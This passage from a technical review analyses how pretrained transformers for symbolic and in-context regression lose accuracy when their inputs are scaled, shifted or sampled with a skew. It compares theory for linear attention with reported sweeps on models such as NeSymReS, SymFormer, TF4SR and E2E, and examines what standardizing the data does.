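new estimate = old estimate + mean of xᵢ(yᵢ − old estimate · xᵢ)
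= old estimate + s · (w − old estimate),

where s is the mean of xᵢ² in the problem data. On familiar data s is 1, so the first layer removes the whole error. The step has exactly the right size because pretraining fitted it to inputs with variance 1.

If a tester multiplies the inputs by c, s becomes c². Each layer now multiplies the remaining error by 1 − c², and after L layers a fraction (1 − c²)^L is left. Squaring gives the prediction error relative to the error of always predicting zero:

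relative error = (1 − c²)^(2L).

Bordelon and colleagues give a general formula for a model's error on inputs with a new covariance. Setting the new covariance to c² times the old one and dividing the result by the error of predicting zero gives the same expression.

| c | ε | Relative error, L = 1 | Relative error, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.48 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 1/2 | −0.30 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
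| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √2 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 9 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 64 | 16,777,216 |

The profile is asymmetric even on a logarithmic axis. When the inputs are too small, every step is too short. With w = 1 and c = 1/2, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.68 over four layers. At worst, the estimate stays at its starting point of zero, so the relative error cannot exceed 1. When the inputs are too large, the steps overshoot the target and the estimates can grow without limit. With w = 1 and c = 2, each layer triples the distance from the target and switches sides, giving estimates of 0, 4, −8, 28 and −80.

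At any depth, adding layers reduces the error when c is below √2 and multiplies it when c is above √2. One layer keeps the relative error under 10% for c between about 0.83 and 1.15. Four layers widen that range, mostly toward smaller inputs, to between about 0.50 and 1.32.

This profile comes from a calculation for an idealized model. Bordelon and colleagues illustrated the brittleness by rotating the covariance, which changes the directions in which the inputs vary most but not their overall size. The error grew with the rotation at every depth.

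The calculation also depends on pretraining with a single input scale. A model pretrained on several scales could learn a smaller step. With a step 0.2 times as large, each layer leaves 80% of the error at both c = 1 and c = 3, and less in between. Eleven layers would then bring the relative error below 1% over the whole range, but the model would no longer reach a perfect answer in one step at c = 1. Bordelon and colleagues similarly found that more layers helped, even with unlimited examples, when they randomly rotated the covariance from one pretraining problem to the next. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) adds that training a linear transformer with more iterations moves it toward general-purpose gradient descent. This improves its results on unfamiliar data even when its error on familiar data is already zero.

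### Trained transformers under scaled inputs

Full transformers do not follow this profile. Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer model with inputs scaled by 1/3, 1/2, 2 and 3. By the formula above, 12 layers of linear attention would have a relative error of 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, at c = 2. The trained transformer's errors with 40 examples are much smaller.

| c | Error as reported | Reported error divided by c² |
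|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.064 |

The last column matters because scaling the inputs also scales the outputs. Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, the number of variables, so always predicting zero scores 1 on undisturbed data. On data scaled by c it scores c², so the errors must also be divided by c² to be comparable across scales. If the reported figures already include this division, the middle column is correct and large inputs do more harm than small ones, as in the theory. If they do not, the last column is correct and small inputs do more harm. At c = 1/3 the model then does worse than predicting zero, which linear attention never does for small inputs.

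The explosive overshoot is absent under either reading. A likely reason is that softmax and layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size, both limit how strongly large inputs can affect the output.

Garg and colleagues also scaled only the query, the input whose output the model has to predict, and left the examples unchanged. The error rose little when they enlarged the query up to twofold or shrank it up to sixteenfold. The model therefore seems to have difficulty mainly with extracting the function from examples of an unfamiliar size, and less with applying it to a query of an unfamiliar size. Linear attention has only the first difficulty, because scaling the examples makes its estimate of w wrong, but its prediction is always proportional to the query.

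Garg and colleagues compared networks with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters and saw no clear trend in error with model size when the inputs were scaled. Under most of their other changes to the data, larger models had lower error.

The model's greater tolerance of scaled weights extends beyond tripling, with errors of only 0.0012 at a factor of 1/3, 0.0008 at 1/2 and 0.0016 at 2. This tolerance depends on the variety of functions in pretraining. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained a similar transformer on problems whose weights always came from a small fixed set, such as 5 or 20 vectors, and found that it was fairly sensitive to scaled weights. This matters for sweeps that scale the inputs but keep the targets, because tripling the inputs of a linear function while keeping its outputs cuts its weights to a third. A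 model pretrained on a narrow range of functions must then handle unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar weights together.

Pathak and colleagues also scaled the inputs. Their transformer still worked to some extent at factors of 0.33, 0.5 and 2, but not at 3. They divided the squared error only by the number of variables, which makes results at small scales look better. A model with the same relative error at 0.33 and 3 would score about 80 times worse at 3.

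Pathak and colleagues' comparison with an ideal method is more informative. For a fixed set of weight vectors, the best possible predictor weighs each vector by how well it fits the examples. Its formula makes no assumption about input size, and they found the predictor less sensitive to input scaling than the transformer. Since the scaled problems were still solvable, much of the transformer's loss must come from what it learned. With scaled weights, the two behaved similarly, so that failure follows from the pretraining distribution.

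### Vision and language models

More recent evidence comes from models that do not take datasets as input. In *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to classify small photographs, then multiplied the normalized pixel values by 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a standard design, Pre-LN, fell from 69.8% to an average of 51.6% over the four scales. The accuracy of the paper's own design, GCT, which renormalizes the network's internal state after every update, fell from 74.2% to 64.1%. On a second dataset, with 200 classes, accuracy fell from 54.9% to 37.3% for Pre-LN and from 59.2% to 49.5% for GCT.

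Architecture can therefore reduce the damage, but GCT still loses about ten points, even though its design makes it insensitive to rescaling of its internal state. One possible reason is that the network adds fixed quantities, such as position codes, to the image before the first normalization, so scaling the image changes their size relative to it. The averages combine shrinking and enlarging, so they don't show whether one does more damage than the other.

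In language models with 124 million parameters, Kim and colleagues multiplied the internal state halfway through the network by 0.1 or by 10 and measured the prediction loss, where lower is better. Shrinking the state raised the Pre-LN model's loss from 3.12 to 10.58, while enlarging it raised the loss to 5.24. In four other designs that leave the running state unnormalized, shrinking the state at this point also did more damage than enlarging it. GCT's loss did not change.

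The structure of a Pre-LN layer suggests why shrinking the state usually does more harm than enlarging it. Each layer normalizes a copy of the state, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original. Normalization removes the scale from the copy, so the next update is the same size whatever the scaling factor c is. If the state has shrunk tenfold, the update is ten times too large relative to it and can overwhelm the information already there, whereas if the state has grown tenfold, the update is ten times too small but the earlier information survives. The effect also depends on where the state is rescaled. When Kim and colleagues rescaled it at the start of the network, a design called LayerScale suffered more from enlarging, with a loss of 22.86, than from shrinking, with a loss of 8.72.

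Garg and colleagues' transformer belongs to the GPT-2 family, which uses the Pre-LN layout. If their reported errors still need to be divided by c², their model also degrades more on small inputs than on large ones, like the language models and unlike linear attention. This agreement is only suggestive, because rescaling an internal state differs from rescaling a dataset. But it is reason enough not to assume that NeSymReS or SymFormer shares linear attention's lopsided profile, and to sweep as far below ε = 0 as above it.

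## Input shifting, and what standardization does about it

To shift the inputs, Voigt and colleagues add the same share of the pretraining domain's width to each of them:

x = x_init + ε(b − a),

where a and b are again the ends of the domain. At ε = 0.1, SymFormer's inputs run from −4 to 6 instead of −5 to 5, and at ε = 1 they run from 5 to 15.

For x² on a symmetric domain, left and right shifts are mirror images, so one side of the sweep mostly repeats the other. The two directions differ for TF4SR because its domain starts at 0.1, so any shift below about −0.01 produces negative inputs, which were not in its pretraining data.

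### Recovery under shifts

In the 50-trial sweep on y = x² by Voigt and colleagues, NeSymReS and SymFormer recovered the formula near ε = 0 but failed almost immediately as ε moved away from 0 in either direction. TF4SR, which had tolerated scaling in one direction, also failed under shifts.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran a similar sweep in June 2026, with 100 runs at each magnitude, for SymFormer, TF4SR and E2E. They started from 100 points placed to suit each model: evenly from −5 to 5 for SymFormer, evenly in log x from 0.1 to 10 for TF4SR, and evenly between about −1.7 and 1.7 for E2E, which is what standardization produces. Recovery again fell sharply as the shift moved away from zero. This benchmark's four authors all worked on the earlier study too, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

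Even a small shift disturbs TF4SR's logarithmic spacing, though it moves few points out of the domain. At ε = 0.1, the half of the inputs that lay between 0.1 and 1 moves into the interval from 1.09 to 1.99, which contained only 13% of the pretraining inputs.

A second test combines shifting and scaling. Voigt and colleagues transform the inputs of x(x + 1) by

x = (x_init + ε₀(b − a)) · 10^ε₁

and map recovery over a grid of ε₀ and ε₁. This is the test in which E2E and SymFormer succeed only in a narrow corridor around zero shift. A matching map of R² separates the two models. SymFormer's accuracy falls as the data move away, while E2E's stays nearly perfect over the whole grid. Away from the corridor, E2E therefore returns formulas that fit the shifted points very well but are not x(x + 1).

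Voigt and colleagues' explanation is that E2E passes its constants to a numerical optimizer and the other models do not. This is probably incomplete, because TF4SR's accuracy also falls even though it outputs placeholders that need fitting too. E2E's formulas are much longer, so its optimizer has more constants to fit.

### How much of the curve is left

A model that fails on shifted data may have little to go on. Over a short interval far from zero, a parabola is almost a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly over an interval with center m and half-width L, the best straight line fits x² with

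R² = 15(m/L)² / (1 + 15(m/L)²).

For a symmetric domain shifted by ε, m/L is 2ε.

| ε | SymFormer's inputs | Share still in the domain | R² of the best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 to 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | −4 to 6 | 90% | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 50% | 0.938 |
| 1 | 5 to 15 | 0% | 0.984 |
| 2 | 15 to 25 | 0% | 0.996 |
| 10 | 95 to 105 | 0% | 0.9998 |

On the interval from 95 to 105, the line that best fits x² is about 200x − 9,992. It is never off by more than 17, while the outputs run from 9,025 to 11,025. But at x = 200 it gives 30,008 instead of 40,000. Exact data would still show that the function isn't linear, because the output rises by 975 from 95 to 100 and by 1,025 from 100 to 105. Random errors of about 7 in the outputs, though, would be as large as the curve's typical deviation from the line.

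Rounding can hide the curvature even without noise. E2E's network receives numbers rounded to four significant digits, as Kamienny and colleagues describe. On the interval from 95 to 105, this turns 10,201 into 10,200, which blurs the parabola but leaves it visible. On the interval from 995 to 1,005, the outputs are close to a million, so they are rounded to the nearest 100 or 1,000. The parabola still differs from its best-fitting line by at most 17, so the curvature disappears from the network's input. The optimizer can use the exact values later, but only to adjust a formula the network has already proposed.

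A failure at ε = 10 is therefore weak evidence against a model. Failure at ε = 0.1 is much stronger evidence, because 90% of the points are still in the domain and a straight line explains just over a third of the variation. The collapse in both sweeps begins around ε = 0.1, so lost information cannot explain it.

### Search programs also depend on the range

Voigt and colleagues contrast this fragility with what they call the inherent robustness of search programs such as PySR. Kahlmeyer and colleagues are more careful and distinguish two ways of searching.

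An enumerating program tries every formula up to a certain size, so it will reach the true formula if that formula is short enough, whatever the input range. Other programs, including genetic ones, sample candidates and then concentrate on formulas similar to those that fit best. The input range affects which formulas fit best, so it can lead these programs toward the true formula or away from it.

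The test on exp(x) − x³ used 100 inputs equally spaced from −5 + ε to 5 + ε, where ε is an absolute distance rather than a fraction of the domain. In this test, the success of two sampling programs varied with the range.

The relative sizes of the two terms suggest why. At ε = −10, the inputs run from −15 to −5. The exponential is then at most 0.007, while the cube ranges from −3,375 to −125, so −x³ alone fits almost perfectly. At ε = 15, the inputs run from 10 to 20, and the exponential reaches 485 million while the cube reaches only 8,000. In both cases, adding the missing term would barely improve the fit, which is what the program rewards.

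The SRBench results show the same division. Exhaustive search recovers 35% of the formulas both inside and outside the transformers' domains, while Operon, a genetic program, drops from 23% inside them to 17% outside them. "Inherently robust" is therefore a fair description of exhaustive search on noise-free data, but it overstates the robustness of PySR, whose recovery falls from 45% to 40%.

Search programs and pretrained transformers still differ in when they fail. The search programs have trouble with exp(x) − x³ on ranges where one of its terms is hard to detect. The transformers fail even on x², which has only one term, after a shift that leaves the parabola clearly visible.

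### What standardization removes

The obvious remedy is to standardize the data. The network then receives z = (x − μ)/σ instead of x, where μ is the mean of the inputs and σ is their standard deviation. Since x = σz + μ, we can calculate the effect on x² exactly. The table assumes that the tester recomputes the targets and that the undisturbed inputs are symmetric around zero.

| What the model standardizes | Target as a function of the input, undisturbed | After scaling by c | After a shift |
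|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x² | x² | x² |
| Inputs | σ²z² | c²σ²z² | (σz + μ)² |
| Inputs and targets | z², centered and rescaled | the same | z² + 2(μ/σ)z, centered and rescaled |

Shifting moves the inputs and leaves the function unchanged unless the inputs are standardized, in which case the values of z stay the same and the function may change.

Scaling multiplies σ by c and leaves the mean at zero. If the model standardizes both the inputs and the targets, the factor c² cancels and the network receives the same numbers as before, so its recovery of x² should not depend on the scale.

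A shift changes μ but not σ. Expanding (σz + μ)² gives σ²z² + 2σμz + μ². Standardizing the targets removes the constant μ² and the overall scale, but not the linear term. For evenly spread inputs, this leaves z² + 6.93εz, where ε is the shift in domain widths, so a shift of one domain width turns a symmetric parabola into something close to a straight line. In theory, a fully standardized model should tolerate scaling but be sensitive to shifts.

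Sensitivity need not mean failure, because the network may have seen off-center data in pretraining. Points between 7 and 9 lie well inside the domain of NeSymReS, but their mean is about 14 standard deviations from zero. Shifting the whole domain by four times its width gives the same ratio μ/σ. The effect of a shift on a standardized model therefore depends on whether pretraining included similar ratios, and distance from the old domain matters only through the ratio.

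E2E standardizes only its inputs. Kamienny and colleagues describe it as insensitive to the scale of the inputs, but the factor c² remains in its targets, and they note that the scale of the inputs reappears in the constants of the formula. E2E must then convert its answer from z back to x. Suppose it finds a(z + k)². Substituting for z gives

(a/σ²)(x − μ + kσ)²,

which is a multiple of x² only if kσ equals μ. When the mean is 100, an error of 0.01% in k leaves (x + 0.01)² or (x − 0.01)², which the recovery test rejects in spite of an almost perfect fit. Under pure scaling both μ and k are zero, so there is nothing to cancel and any value of a passes. The optimizer can correct k when the data are exact, but the scoring still makes shifts harder than scaling.

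E2E's narrow corridor on x(x + 1) is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence about standardization. The test shifts the inputs before scaling them, so μ/σ depends only on ε₀, and E2E's recovery varied mainly with ε₀. But SymFormer, which does not standardize its data, has a similar corridor.

If the tester keeps the old targets, the network in a model that standardizes its inputs receives the same numbers after any shift or positive scaling, so the sweep tests only the conversion back to x.

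### A sweep that contradicts the algebra

Voigt and colleagues trained two versions of their own transformer, one on raw inputs and one on standardized inputs, both with a domain from −10 to 10, and tested each on the four perturbations of x². They report that the standardized version had high recovery in a narrow window of shifts but collapsed immediately under scaling, while the raw version tolerated some scaling but failed completely under shifts. These results are the opposite of what the algebra predicts.

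The paper does not say exactly what was standardized. It mentions standardizing the inputs but not this model's targets, and it does not explain how a formula in z becomes a formula in x. That conversion matters because the pretraining formulas had at most one constant each. On shifted inputs, the parabola x² becomes σ²(z + μ/σ)² when written in z, which needs two. A network that answers in z would therefore struggle with most shifts, while one that receives z but gives its formula in x could return x².

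If the targets were left raw, that could explain part of the scaling result. Scaled points still lie on y = x², so the raw version sees more of a familiar curve, while the standardized version sees y = 33c²z², a parabola whose steepness changes with the scale factor c. But shifted points also lie on y = x², and the raw version reportedly does worse on those.

Another possibility is that the labels of the two curves were swapped. The caption to this sweep gives the raw version as the solid blue line and the standardized version as the dashed yellow line, but the colors are reversed in the caption to the next experiment on the same two models. If the labels were swapped, the standardized version would tolerate scaling and fail under shifts, as expected from the algebra, and the raw version would behave much like NeSymReS and SymFormer. Only the code or the underlying results could confirm this,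 and a swap would not resolve every conflict between the sweep and what else is known about the two models.

### The same models outside their domain

Voigt and colleagues also tested both versions on the SRBench formulas, with uniformly drawn points. The recovery rates were:

| Version | Whole domain | Smaller cube inside | Cube outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Standardized inputs | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

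In an outside cube, at least one variable covers an interval that does not include zero, so its mean lies more than 1.7 standard deviations from zero, a shift of at least half a domain width. The cubes also vary widely in size. The standardized version kept its recovery rate across these shifts and sizes, so it cannot be generally brittle under either scaling or shifting. This result is hard to reconcile with the sweep on x² under either labeling.

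The standardized version probably tolerates shifts because of its pretraining. Both versions were trained on points from randomly placed clusters, many of them off-center, so the standardized version was trained on a wide range of μ/σ.

Standardization reduced recovery inside the domain by a third. It discards the location and scale of the inputs, which are useful clues when the data are familiar. A network that receives raw inputs can use the fact that the output at x = 2 is 4, while one that receives only z has to infer the formula from the shape of the curve. The pattern was similar when the test points followed a Gaussian distribution. Recovery fell from 0.40 inside the domain to 0.09 outside it with raw inputs, and from 0.25 to 0.17 with standardized inputs.

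The third experiment placed the data in cubical shells around the domain, from 10 to 90 units beyond it. The raw version's recovery dropped to near zero in the first shell. The standardized version started lower but declined only gradually.

The shells that Voigt and colleagues present as a test of increasing shifts are centered on the domain, so the mean of each variable stays near zero while its spread grows. This is closer to scaling, though not pure scaling, because each shell is hollow and the inputs to a formula with one variable split into two separate groups. The hollow matters less with three variables, because a point in a distant shell needs only one variable near the edge, and the other two can lie anywhere in between.

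They list examples of formulas that the standardized version recovered both inside and outside the domain, and of others that it recovered only inside.

| Recovered inside and outside | Recovered only inside |
|---|---|
| x₀x₁x₃/x₂ | −x₀x₁ cos(x₂) |
| x₀x₁²/2 | x₀x₁x₂ sin(x₃) |
| x₀/(4πx₁²) | −sin(x₀) + 0.5 sin(x₀ − x₁) |
| √(x₀x₁/x₂) | 1/(x₂/x₁ + 1/x₀) |
| −x₀x₁ − x₁² + 2x₁ | x₂/(1 − x₁/x₀) |

Products and powers survive, while sines and rational forms fail. Voigt and colleagues suggest that standardization leaves the structure of products and powers largely intact. This is true of a change of scale but not of a shift, which turns x₀x₁ into (σ₀z₀ + μ₀)(σ₁z₁ + μ₁), which expands to a sum of four terms. That products survive is therefore another sign that the shells acted mainly as a change of scale.

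Scaling explains most of the list. If every input grows by a factor c, the first four formulas on the left change only by a constant factor. A sine changes shape, because sin x completes about 3 periods between −10 and 10 and about 32 between −100 and 100. In 1/(x₂/x₁ + 1/x₀), the term 1/x₀ shrinks while x₂/x₁ stays the same, so x₀ has less effect on the output.

The last row does not fit the pattern. The model recovered the formula on the left even though 2x₁ shrinks relative to the other two terms. Scaling only multiplies the formula on the right by c, but the model failed to recover it. That formula diverges where x₀ and x₁ are equal, and a few enormous outputs may have dominated the data, although that can also happen inside the domain.

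### Two verdicts on standardization

Voigt and colleagues assess standardization differently in the main text and the supplement. In the main text, they argue that it is not a solution, because it changes the range of the numbers but not the structure of the function. A model learns how functions look over its pretraining domain and will not recognize one that behaves differently elsewhere. In the supplement, they call standardization crucial for performance outside that domain, though not a complete solution.

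The evidence for the first conclusion is mainly that E2E fails to recover formulas. But E2E recovers none inside its domain either, so we can't tell from its score whether standardization protects recovery when the inputs are shifted.

The two versions of their own transformer are a better comparison, since they differ only in standardization. Standardizing raised recovery outside the domain from 0.09 to 0.23, which closes almost half of the gap to PySR's 0.40 and supports the conclusion in the supplement. The argument in the main text still holds for functions like the sine, because no change of units reduces 32 periods to 3.

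### Standardization in newer models

A different group tested the conversion back to x directly in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*. Their transformer receives standardized inputs and raw targets, but it was pretrained to output the formula in terms of the original inputs. An optimizer then fits the constants to the raw data. The same network can also be used the way E2E is, by treating its output as a formula in z and replacing z with its expression in x.

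On 129 synthetic problems with physically realistic ranges, the default method solved 17% and substitution solved 57%. In materials science, where temperatures run from 273 to 543, substitution raised the share solved from 26% to 84%. PySR solved 65% of all the problems when given 10 seconds for each, and 99% when given 30 minutes.

A problem counted as solved when R² reached 0.99, so these rates measure how often the fit was close, not whether the correct formula was recovered. On a range from 273 to 543, for example, a straight line fits x² with an R² of 0.993 and would count as a solution. Some of the gain in materials science may therefore come from approximations that work only because the range is narrow compared with its distance from zero. On test points outside the original range, substitution raised the overall share of problems solved only from 6% to 19%.

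Substitution also writes the mean and standard deviation of the problem data into the formula as constants, and errors in these constants affect predictions more as the inputs move away from that data. On SRBench's physics formulas with 10% noise, the substituted formulas solved 89% of problems within the original range but fewer than 5% when the test inputs lay 128 range-widths away. The default method still solved 26% at that distance. A scientist who wants a law to hold beyond the measured range may be better off without standardization, even though it lets the model accept unfamiliar units.

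Otte and colleagues standardize inputs and targets throughout, and they train their model, RASR, on the forms that shifts produce. Their generator applies a scale and an offset to the argument of every power, root, sine or similar operator, so a square appears in pretraining as (c₀z + c₁)², the same form as (σz + μ)². For powers, the offset is typically about 4 and the median scale about 1.6, which corresponds to a mean about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, or a shift of about three quarters of a domain width. Inputs from 95 to 105 have a mean 35 standard deviations from zero and would still be unusual in pretraining.

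RASR ranked first on real datasets, which suggests that a model can fully standardize its data and still predict well at arbitrary scales. The ranking does not show how much standardization contributed. In the closest comparison, a smaller RASR had an average error gap to the best method of 9.5%, against 18.3% for a version trained on older-style synthetic data, but the new training recipe changed the realism of the inputs, the choice of constants and the noise. Even on problems with known laws, Otte and colleagues scored RASR by how closely its formulas fit, not by whether they were equivalent to the true ones.

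Standardizing a time-series model's inputs may not be enough if training reverses it too early. Such a model typically subtracts an offset from a series, divides by a scale b such as its standard deviation, and predicts the continuation. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) examines training that converts the prediction back to the original units before measuring the error. With squared error, this conversion multiplies each series' influence on the weights by b². For the same error in standardized units, a series with b = 10 counts 100 times as much as one with b = 1.

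The remedy is to measure the error in standardized units and convert back to original units only for the final forecast. Stepka and colleagues prove that multiplying any training series by a positive constant then leaves training unchanged, provided the offset and scale used to standardize it change by the same factor. They pretrained four kinds of model both ways, and the scale-invariant version had lower error in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on one group of benchmarks and 21.9% on another. Of the 21 published models whose method they could determine, 14 measured the error in original units.

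Their result carries over only in part to models that take a dataset as input. In forecasting, the past and future of a series share the same units, so standardization completely removes a constant added to the whole series. In y = x², shifting the inputs changes the outputs by different amounts, and the term 2(μ/σ)z remains after standardization. The unequal weighting can arise with in-context regression, where training also penalizes numerical errors. It does not arise in the same way in NeSymReS or E2E, because their training compares the symbols of two formulas, and a wrong symbol incurs the same penalty whether the outputs are near 1 or near a million.

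## Changed sampling distributions

Changing the sampling distribution alters how densely the inputs fill their range, but not the range itself. For example, a chemist who can set a temperature anywhere between 0 and 100 degrees might take most readings near 100, where the reaction is faster. The readings still cover the same interval and follow the same law, but they contain less information about low temperatures. Shifting the range would instead add temperatures outside it, such as 150 degrees.

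Resampling within a model's pretraining domain produces no out-of-domain inputs, so any drop in recovery must come from how the points are arranged. Either the arrangement is unfamiliar to the model, or the points show less of the curve.

### The power-law skew

Voigt and colleagues crowd the points toward one end of the range with a power law:

x = a + (b − a) · u^exp(−ε), where u = (x_init − a)/(b − a).

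Here u is a point's original position as a fraction of the range, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. The two ends stay fixed for every ε. At ε = 0 the exponent is 1 and no point moves. At ε = 1 the exponent is 0.37, and a point at 0.25 moves to 0.60. At ε = −1 the exponent is 2.72, and the same point moves to 0.02.

To see what this does to a whole sample, write v for the new position and k for e^ε, so that v = u^(1/k). If the original points are uniform, the chance that u is at most t is t. The new position v is at most t exactly when u is at most t^k, so

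P(v ≤ t) = t^k.

This is the Beta(k, 1) distribution. Its mean is k/(k + 1), which equals 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), and its variance is k/((k + 1)²(k + 2)).

The two directions differ in variance but not in mean. The table gives the mean and standard deviation as fractions of the range. The last column applies to y = x² on a range symmetric around zero.

| ε | Mean | Standard deviation | Points in the emptier half | R² of the best line |
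|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 9% | 0.56 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 23% | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.6% | 0.94 |

Positive skew squeezes the data more than negative skew. At ε = 2, the exponent is so small that only points starting in the lowest 0.6% of the range stay in the left half. At ε = −2, most points end up close to the left end, but a point that starts at 0.9 only moves to 0.46, so a long tail remains. Mild negative skew widens the sample slightly, with the standard deviation peaking at 0.30 near ε = −0.5.

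The difference comes from the tail. The middle half of the points spans a similar share of the range at both extremes, 13% at ε = 2 and 12% at ε = −2. But some points still lie on the far arm of the parabola at ε = −2, while almost none do at ε = 2. With 100 points from −10 to 10, fewer than one on average is negative at ε = 2. Although the sweep was meant to hold the range fixed, in practice the range has then moved to roughly 0 to 10.

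### A mirrored version

The cure is to measure positive skew from the other end. For negative ε, the tester keeps the original rule. For positive ε, the new position is

v = 1 − (1 − u)^exp(ε).

This compresses the distance from the right end in the same way that negative skew compresses the distance from the left. The mean is still 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), but the standard deviation is now 0.29 at ε = ±1 and 0.22 at ε = ±2.

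An even function on a symmetric range then serves as a control. Since x² has the same value at x and −x, reversing the signs of the inputs turns a dataset at ε = 1 into one at ε = −1 with the same outputs. The two datasets contain the same amount of information about the parabola, so any difference in recovery beyond chance comes from the model. The tester can also remove chance differences between samples by reusing the points from the negative side with their input signs reversed. The control would not work with x(x + 1), whose lowest point is at −0.5, or with exp(x), which is nearly flat at one end and steep at the other.

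TF4SR's domain, 0.1 to 10, contains no negative numbers, so a tester could skew log x around x = 1 instead of skewing x around 0. The mirror image of x is then 1/x. Replacing x with 1/x and y with 1/y leaves y = x² unchanged, so the points on both sides of x = 1 still lie on the same curve, although their outputs differ in size.

### Recovery of x² under skew

Voigt and colleagues found that NeSymReS and SymFormer keep a high recovery rate over a wide range of negative ε, although both had failed almost immediately under scaling and shifting. SymFormer's recovery declines asymmetrically.

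In the shifting sweep, a shift by a tenth of the domain's width was enough to start the collapse. Negative skew at ε = −0.5 moves the mean further, by 12% of the range, but keeps every point inside the domain. The models therefore seem to tolerate an off-center mean, and the few points that a shift pushes outside the domain may do more harm than a large rearrangement inside it.

NeSymReS's tolerance is not surprising, because its random sub-intervals made many of its pretraining datasets off-center and crowded. SymFormer's tolerance is more surprising, because its pretraining points normally covered the whole domain evenly.

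The lopsided sweep may explain part of SymFormer's asymmetry, because positive ε hides more of the parabola than negative ε does. This would also fit the contrast with NeSymReS, whose pretraining on narrow intervals should have prepared it for squeezed data. But Voigt and colleagues ran only the unmirrored version, so this explanation is untested.

Another possible cause is that SymFormer's generator tries positive inputs first when a formula is undefined on part of the range. In pretraining, datasets with only positive inputs would then often have come from logarithms and roots, so the model might predict such formulas more often when nearly all the points are positive. A mirrored sweep would distinguish the two explanations, because the asymmetry should shrink only if the sweep caused it.

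When Voigt and colleagues also ran the skew on the two versions of their own transformer, the version with standardized inputs failed immediately, while the version with raw inputs recovered x² over a broader but inconsistent range. The algebra of standardization predicts this order. At ε = 1, inputs between −10 and 10 have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 4.1, so in standardized units the parabola becomes z² + 2.3z, apart from a constant and an overall factor. The raw version still receives points on y = x² at familiar values of x. This result is evidence against the suspicion that Voigt and colleagues swapped the labels of the two curves, which would have explained their scaling and shifting results. It is still puzzling that the standardized version failed so quickly, because its pretraining included many off-center clusters.

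### TF4SR and its benchmark points

TF4SR was pretrained on log-uniform inputs, so a benchmark with uniform inputs already tests it under changed sampling. A log-uniform sample between 0.1 and 10 has a mean of 2.15, which a uniform sample reaches at a skew of about ε = −1.3. If the sweep on x² started from uniform points, TF4SR's recovery should therefore peak near −1.3 rather than at zero. Voigt and colleagues describe the skew as a departure from each model's native distribution, which suggests that they started from log-uniform points.

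Their test on x(x + 1) gives some reason to doubt their suspicion that the mismatch is the main cause of TF4SR's low benchmark score. They spaced the starting points evenly in log x, as in pretraining, and TF4SR still recovered the formula almost nowhere, so familiar sampling is evidently not enough even for this short formula. Repeating the benchmark with log-uniform points would show how many of the other failures familiar sampling can prevent.

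### Changing the examples or only the query

Studies of in-context regression usually draw inputs from a normal distribution, which has no fixed range to preserve. The nearest equivalent of changed sampling is to change the covariance so that some variables vary more than in pretraining and others less, while the total variance stays the same.

In 2023, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett worked out the consequences for a single layer of linear attention in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. With several input variables and long pretraining prompts, the trained model predicts

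x_query · Λ⁻¹ · mean(yᵢxᵢ),

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs in pretraining. If the examples have covariance Λ′ and the true weights are w, the mean on the right approaches Λ′w as the examples accumulate. The model in effect uses the weights Λ⁻¹Λ′w, which are correct only if the two covariances match.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables each had variance 1 in pretraining but have variances 1.9 and 0.1 in the examples. The total variance is still 2, so the overall scale of the inputs has not changed. The model's first weight is 1.9 times the true weight, and its second is 0.1 times the true weight. If the true weights are equal in size, the model's squared error is 81% of the error from always predicting zero, while least squares remains exact.

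Changing only the query distribution does no such damage if the examples match pretraining and there are enough of them. The model then has the right weights and can apply them to a query from almost any distribution. With few examples, however, a query perpendicular to all of them gets a prediction of zero, because they contain no information about that direction.

Symbolic regression models never receive a query, so varying the sampling distribution for NeSymReS or SymFormer always changes the examples, which is the harmful case in this theory.

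Skew changes both the mean and the spread of the inputs, and these changes need different remedies. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that centering the inputs makes an approximate model of attention insensitive to a changed mean. A changed covariance still moves the model's predictions away from the best possible ones, because its weights were fitted to the old covariance.

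Softmax attention can fail even on inputs made entirely from familiar directions. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze a one-layer transformer whose inputs all come from a small set of perpendicular unit vectors. To answer a query, the model must attend mostly to the examples with the same vector as the query and copy their output. Deng and colleagues then replace the set with a new one.

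Small changes to the vectors do little harm, but the model does no better than random guessing when the new vectors are perpendicular to all the old ones. It can also fail on a new vector that lies in the span of the old ones. For example, if there are four old vectors and the query is half their sum, the model spreads its attention equally over all the examples and again can only guess.

Fine-tuning on the new inputs repairs these errors. Deng and colleagues show that it also keeps strengthening attention to the correct old vector, while interference from the incorrect ones may rise or fall. Accuracy on the old inputs can therefore improve or decline, depending on how the two sets of inputs are related.

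### Pretraining on varied inputs

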